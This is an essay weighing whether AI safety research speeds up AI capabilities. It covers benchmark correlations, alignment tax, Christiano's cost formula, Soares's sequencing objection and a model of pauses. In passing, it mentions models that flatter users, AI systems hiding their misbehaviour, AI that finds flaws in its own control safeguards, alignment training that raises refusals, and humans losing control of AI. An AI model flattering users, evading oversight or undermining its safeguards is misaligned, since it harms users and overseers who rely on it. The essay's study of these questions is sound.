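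Another commenter thought interpretability was harmful on balance because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it, so capabilities researchers will get more use out of any general insight. Somebody replied that one more way to do something may not help much when many already exist, whereas a first workable approach to a hard problem can help enormously. That is a good reply, but it depends on interpretability eventually producing such an approach. The critic suggested studying models' values rather than their general workings, so that the results would be useful mainly for alignment.

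### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging safety work by measurement. Suppose a researcher wants to raise model A's score on some measure of safety, and could produce either model B, which is safer than A but no more capable, or model C, which is as safe as B by that measure but more capable than A. C's added capability is a capabilities externality. They prefer B because greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but can also help it cause harm, so C's overall effect is unclear.

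Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a system detects inputs unlike its training data and can raise an alarm. More accurate image-recognition models were generally better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a more accurate model. That model would be no safer than expected for its accuracy. Other methods improved detection without changing accuracy much, and they count these as real safety progress.

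They recommend improving the "safety-capabilities ratio", which is hard to take literally because the two scores have different units. It works better to compare a model with others of the same accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models with 70% accuracy catch 60% of anomalies, and those with 80% accuracy catch 70%. A new model with 80% accuracy that catches 70% only follows the trend. One with 70% accuracy that catches 70% is ten points above the trend. One with 80% accuracy that catches 78% is eight points above it, but its higher accuracy is a capabilities externality.

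One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then use the results. Chain-of-thought monitoring fits this answer fairly well, since companies had commercial reasons to build reasoning models anyway. A bigger gap in the framework is that it measures what a model can do but not whether safety makes the model easier to sell, so a model that wins over nervous customers by being safer would appear to have no externality.

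### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, later tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

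They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

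| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
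| TAP | Resists automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two capabilities benchmarks was 67.5%, so MT-Bench ranked models much as an ordinary capabilities test would, and Chatbot Arena came close. This is unsurprising because both reward helpful answers, but Ren and colleagues were objecting to the use of such scores as evidence of alignment. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. The negative correlations matter just as much, because they mean that the more capable models in the sample tended to do worse on those measures. The figures date from 2024 and cover models far weaker than current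 ones, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B.

### Why the correlations don't show that safety work causes general progress

Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their results don't show what happens when a researcher applies a safety method to one of them. More training compute can raise a model's safety and capabilities scores at the same time. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with training compute, slightly higher than their correlation with capabilities.

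The study's own results on *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, illustrate the problem. The Brier score measures calibration by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Across chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But the score has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

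Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose a model always says it is 90% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If a researcher teaches it to say 60% instead, the score improves to 0.24, but the model gets no more answers right. This safety project has no capabilities externality, despite the 95.5% correlation. A measure that uses only the first part of the score had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

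Real training can also raise a model's TruthfulQA score while lowering its mathematics score, even though the 81.2% correlation would lead one to expect both to rise. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the strength of alignment in Qwen2.5-7B raised its TruthfulQA score from 56 to 61 but lowered its score on a mathematics test from 82 to 66. In a Llama model of similar size, the TruthfulQA score rose by seven points and the mathematics score fell by two.

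Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but say such norms have been weak in the past, because people under pressure to improve a popular safety score will do so by making models more capable. Their correlations are good evidence of that temptation and support the advice to report such correlations with every new benchmark.

### Later tests of safety benchmarks

The correlations may also depend on which models and scoring rules researchers choose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models correctly judged safe had only a 16% correlation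 with that test, down from 85% when the researchers had tested just nine models.

Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks in seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but it disappeared when they compared 18 models. The earlier study had a larger sample, but even with 26 independent models, Chatbot Arena's 62.1% would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 31% to 81%, so its distance from the 67.5% average means little. The contrast between MT-Bench and the strongly negative results is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

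In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison, which needs a meaningful safety score, because a model can go up on one score and down on another with the same label.

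### Does safety training cost performance?

Safety training often makes models worse at ordinary tasks, which suggests that alignment research is not simply capabilities research. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this alignment tax, which it calls a safety tax, as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. Because this compares the same model before and after training, it is a much better test of what safety training does than a correlation across models.

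*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Conversely, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Li and colleagues found that improving a model's abilities by training it on written-out reasoning can severely damage its safety.

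The 2025 survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the evidence doesn't justify this and that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together. That seems right, because the size of the loss depends on the method. Some researchers have tried to reduce it by not changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or by using shorter reasoning examples in safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports better alignment from adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

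Some apparent losses in capability are refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models and found that alignment training made them refuse sensitive questions more often. Average accuracy on the questions they did answer rose from about 0.48 for models without alignment training to 0.66 for models with the full set of training stages. Part of the rise could come from models declining questions they would have got wrong, but the results show no sign that the training erased what they knew.

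These results and the gains in truthfulness count against Nielsen's statement that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, if he means that it makes models better at tasks. His commercial argument still stands, because a bank might accept slightly worse mathematics from a model that never leaks customers' data. Measuring this commercial effect would require knowing which products companies would have held back, and which customers would have stayed away, without the safety work.

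## How much acceleration would outweigh the gain in safety?

To decide whether to accept a capabilities externality, researchers need to know both its size and how much harm the extra speed does compared with the good their research does. Christiano proposed a way to estimate this comparison in a comment on Conjecture's essay, because he thought the essay needed numbers to be useful.

### Christiano's formula

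Let A be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Let B be how much they speed up capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. Let C be the harm of getting capabilities a month sooner, divided by the good of getting safety research a month sooner. Then

harm ÷ good = A × B × C

Suppose safety researchers make up 10% of the field. If they all spent a month on capabilities, they would add about 10% of a month's progress. If their safety work accidentally advances capabilities a tenth as much as direct work would, a month of it adds about 1% of a month's progress. If a month of capabilities progress does as much harm as ten months of safety research does good, the harm from their work is about 10% of the good.

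| A | B | C | Harm as a share of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 (100%) | 10 | 100% (break-even) |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1,000% |

Christiano's own guesses are in the top two rows. He thought many people in AI safety would put B closer to 1, or even 10 for good alignment work, and he considered this the most interesting disagreement.

All three inputs are guesses. A should be the easiest to measure, but Christiano's range spans a factor of ten because people disagree about what counts as safety research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking the number of researchers, among other things, to compare progress in safety with progress in capabilities. They think outsiders could start estimating that number from public sources.

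C is above 1 because a month lost to faster capabilities is also a month lost for regulators, security engineers and everyone else preparing. Christiano chose 10 because he assumed that safety research is about a tenth of all useful preparation. He expected C to rise as the world responded to AI, so his 2023 figure is probably too low now. If C were 50, the second row would show 50% instead of 10%.

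He also thought the formula overstated the harm, because capabilities research is less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest includes more computing power, experience with products and newly trained staff. After adjusting for this, he lowered his estimate to about 1%. Safety researchers could try to avoid the harm by giving up the riskiest 30% of their topics, but they would then crowd into the remaining ones and lose more than 30% of their output.

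This calculation is limited because it describes only an average. With Christiano's inputs, all safety researchers together speed up capabilities by A × B, or 0.1–1%. Yet he guessed that he alone had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. If both figures are roughly right, a few people cause much of the harm, so a low average gives little reassurance to somebody deciding whether to start another project like RLHF.

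The formula works better for a single project, with B estimated for that project. A project that does half as much for safety as the average one breaks even at half the usual B, and one that does nothing for safety can't break even. Christiano suspected that people who call a project harmful on balance often just think it doesn't make AI safer, and he wanted them to argue that directly.

### Soares's objection about sequence

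Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, occasionally heard researchers say that their work was good because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because some steps in alignment must be done one after another.

Many people can study how current models behave at the same time, so a larger field finishes that work sooner. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is harder to divide up, since each idea may depend on the last. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and 900 researcher-years of work that people can share out, and very powerful AI is 26 years away. A project that completed all 900 researcher-years but brought AI two years closer would leave 24 years for the sequential work, one year less than it needs.

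Soares used the same reasoning against capabilities researchers who promise to pause just before AI becomes dangerous and expect many more talented people to work on alignment then. He replied that the extra people would add researcher-years but few calendar years, and that a field which has to rethink its basic concepts three times won't do so in five years, however many people join.

Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment work is sequential while capabilities work can be done in parallel, and said that Soares hadn't really given evidence or an argument for it. That is a little harsh, since Soares pointed to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which needed somebody to think for years. These examples show that some problems need such work, but not that alignment is one of them. Capabilities research also has steps that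 must happen in order. For example, nobody could usefully apply RLHF to language models before there were good language models.

The toy example also has a sharp threshold. With 26 years available and 25 needed, losing a few weeks does no harm, but losing two years means failure. In reality nobody knows how much time there is to spare, so every lost month carries some risk. If, to use invented numbers, anything from a ten-year shortfall to a ten-year surplus is equally likely, each lost month lowers the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. Habryka's upper estimate of the time lost to ChatGPT's release, 16 weeks, would lower it by about 1.5 points.

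Soares did not oppose all alignment research. He was more favourable to theoretical work on how minds pursue goals, even though some of it might advance capabilities, as long as researchers did not publish anything especially likely to speed up AI.

### Does safety research need more capable models?

If alignment research depends on having advanced systems to work with, slowing AI down also slows alignment down, so safety research that speeds up AI does less damage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build human-level AI but gives two reasons to think alignment does depend on advanced systems: researchers who study weak systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones, and capable systems can do alignment research themselves.

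In 2026, an analyst tested the general claim by having a language model grade 477 safety papers and posts, mostly from 2023 to 2025. In the model's grading, 64% established their main result with no AI model or with models well behind the best of their time. Another 33% benefited from stronger models but did not need them. Only 13, or 2.7%, needed a frontier model. One of these introduced a method in which OpenAI's o1 reasons about written safety rules before answering.

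The share needing frontier models rose to 7% among the most cited quarter of papers. All 43 theoretical papers and most interpretability papers could have been done without frontier models, but most work on evaluating models benefited from stronger ones. The grading was rough, and when the analyst checked ten papers by hand, five grades differed by one level. The sample also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, which one would expect to depend most on frontier models.

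These results are good evidence against the idea that safety researchers must work at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that safety could progress without advances in capabilities, because models behind the frontier today were at or near it a few years ago. The share of work that needed no strong model fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, around the time good chat models became available. Safety researchers seem to need somebody to advance capabilities, but they can usually wait and use the results later, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised.

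The argument about AI as a researcher is harder to test on past papers. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate, so the essay proposes automating the checkable work first and using a great deal of it to make automating the rest safe. If this succeeded, it would also weaken Soares's objection, since AI systems might get through a long sequence of ideas much faster than people. Chan and colleagues are less sure that automation would favour safety, which may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

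### The 2026 dispute over conceptual reasoning

Some safety researchers are trying to make AI better at the kind of thinking used in alignment research. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, leads work on *conceptual reasoning*, or reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as how an agent should choose when it faces a copy of itself. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page from the training programme MATS, concedes that many skills useful for this work, including coding and some forecasting, also cause AI risk. The group therefore looks for skills that ordinary training neglects or even damages, since such training can, for example, teach models to flatter their users.

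A critic argued in a 2026 forum post that this is a bad bet. AI systems are poor at alignment research because they reason badly about messy questions and become unreliable when there is no answer to check, and the same faults hold back their capabilities research. Methods that look narrow have also spread before. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it helped lead to reasoning models. Faster AI research would leave less time for slower plans, such as campaigning for a pause or developing technology to verify how countries use their computing power. The critic also doubted that skill was the main obstacle to handing alignment research to AI, since people would first have to trust the AI.

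Oesterheld's side accepted that new training techniques tend to spread, but argued that collections of philosophical examples don't help much elsewhere. Capabilities researchers often tell them that their material is too far from what customers want. They compared their work to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers. A model could become far better at debating ethics in Ainu without becoming much better at debating ethics in general. They also argued that philosophy would be an odd place for a company to start if it wanted more inventive AI researchers, because philosophy has no clear test of whether an answer works. The company could instead have a model attempt a programming problem repeatedly and reward the rare clever solution that works.

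Their other argument is that AI companies already work so hard on general skills that a small group can add little. The critic thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, because the two kinds of skill overlap. Both claims can be true if the overlap is small and companies neglect conceptual reasoning because it earns them little. This is a disagreement about B, and an experiment could narrow it. Researchers could train one copy of a model on conceptual arguments, leave another unchanged, and compare both on philosophy and on AI research tasks. The critic said that examples of improving a narrow skill without a general method that others could reuse would be persuasive.

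Oesterheld's side worried more about skills that companies do not deliberately train but that would help an AI take power, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to control it. A small group could make a real difference to those skills, because nobody else is trying to improve them. On trust, they answered that current models are aligned well enough for extra competence to help, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. That reply is fair for research that people can check, but less reassuring for conceptual work, where a subtly bad argument may be hard to spot.

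### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

To improve conceptual reasoning, researchers need a way to measure it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The human raters gave nearly full marks to the objection that the second premise is a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. They gave almost no credit to the tempting objection that the first premise already contains an "ought", because reporting somebody's moral belief isn't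 a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of that objection at 0.9 out of 1.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents an index that takes 60% of its score from an enlarged version of this dataset. The dataset now has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and a model scores well if its ratings match the human ones. Another 20% comes from consistency. A model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about agents that interact with copies of themselves.

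On this scale, 0 is random guessing. Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge of arguments would score about 85 on the largest of the three parts. With perfect scores on the other two, the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model tested by August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

This rise doesn't show differential progress, because the trend follows each company's most capable model at the time of release, and general capabilities were rising too. Cooper and colleagues had found in 2025 that scores on the earlier dataset rose with general capabilities. To show differential progress, a model would have to reason better about concepts than other models of similar general ability.

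Two results suggest that practice at mathematics and code did not carry over well to philosophy. Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many outside benchmarks but not on this index, and in the 2025 tests, letting models reason at length before answering usually didn't improve their ratings. But the dispute is mostly about whether skill at philosophy carries over to AI research, which the index doesn't test.

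### What a delay is worth

Christiano's formula takes the harm of losing a month as given. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, shows how much that harm depends on the productivity of safety research. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. These numbers are judgements, and other forecasters give much lower ones.

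In the model, a company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Danger comes both from operating a capable AI system (a state risk, in Bostrom's terms) and from advancing to a stronger one (a step risk). Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and what researchers learn from early systems makes later ones safer.

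Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe strikes per month, and adds it up over time. A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. If the company later follows the same path it would have followed anyway, a short pause is worth

(m × H) − w

per month. H is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard of the current model while everyone waits. At the start, m is 0.086, H is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. By month 16 the value is negative. The current model is already dangerous by then, and there is little left ahead for new knowledge to protect.

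Nobody has measured m. Gan chose it so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which was the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of outside risk assessments. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same calculation would give a risk of about 57% with the pause. If the research achieved nothing, a pause would slightly increase the risk, since people would spend an extra year with a somewhat dangerous model.

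That last result changes if computing power keeps growing during the pause. The company then resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the most dangerous levels, so even a year of research that achieves nothing lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry about an overhang, which is that catching up quickly after a pause adds risk. The result depends on Gan's assumption that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If danger rises more steeply with speed, the catch-up could add risk. Slowing capabilities research throughout the period, instead of pausing early, raises the risk by about 5 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer with its most dangerous models.

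Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard at about 0.05 and to delay AI by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so it would have to halve almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

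If productivity is above 69%, one workable policy is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI along the original path. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so capabilities research will need only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for two and a half years.

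Gan's comparison of pause dates leaves out spillovers from safety research to capabilities, but its numbers can still be used to estimate Christiano's C. At the start of the period, losing a month adds 0.117 to the hazard, and an extra month's worth of safety knowledge would remove about 0.119. C is about 1 here because safety research is the only preparation in the model. Christiano's figure of 10 reflects all the other preparation that people might do with the time. If they did none of it, and A were 10%, B would have to be 10 for the harm to equal the good.
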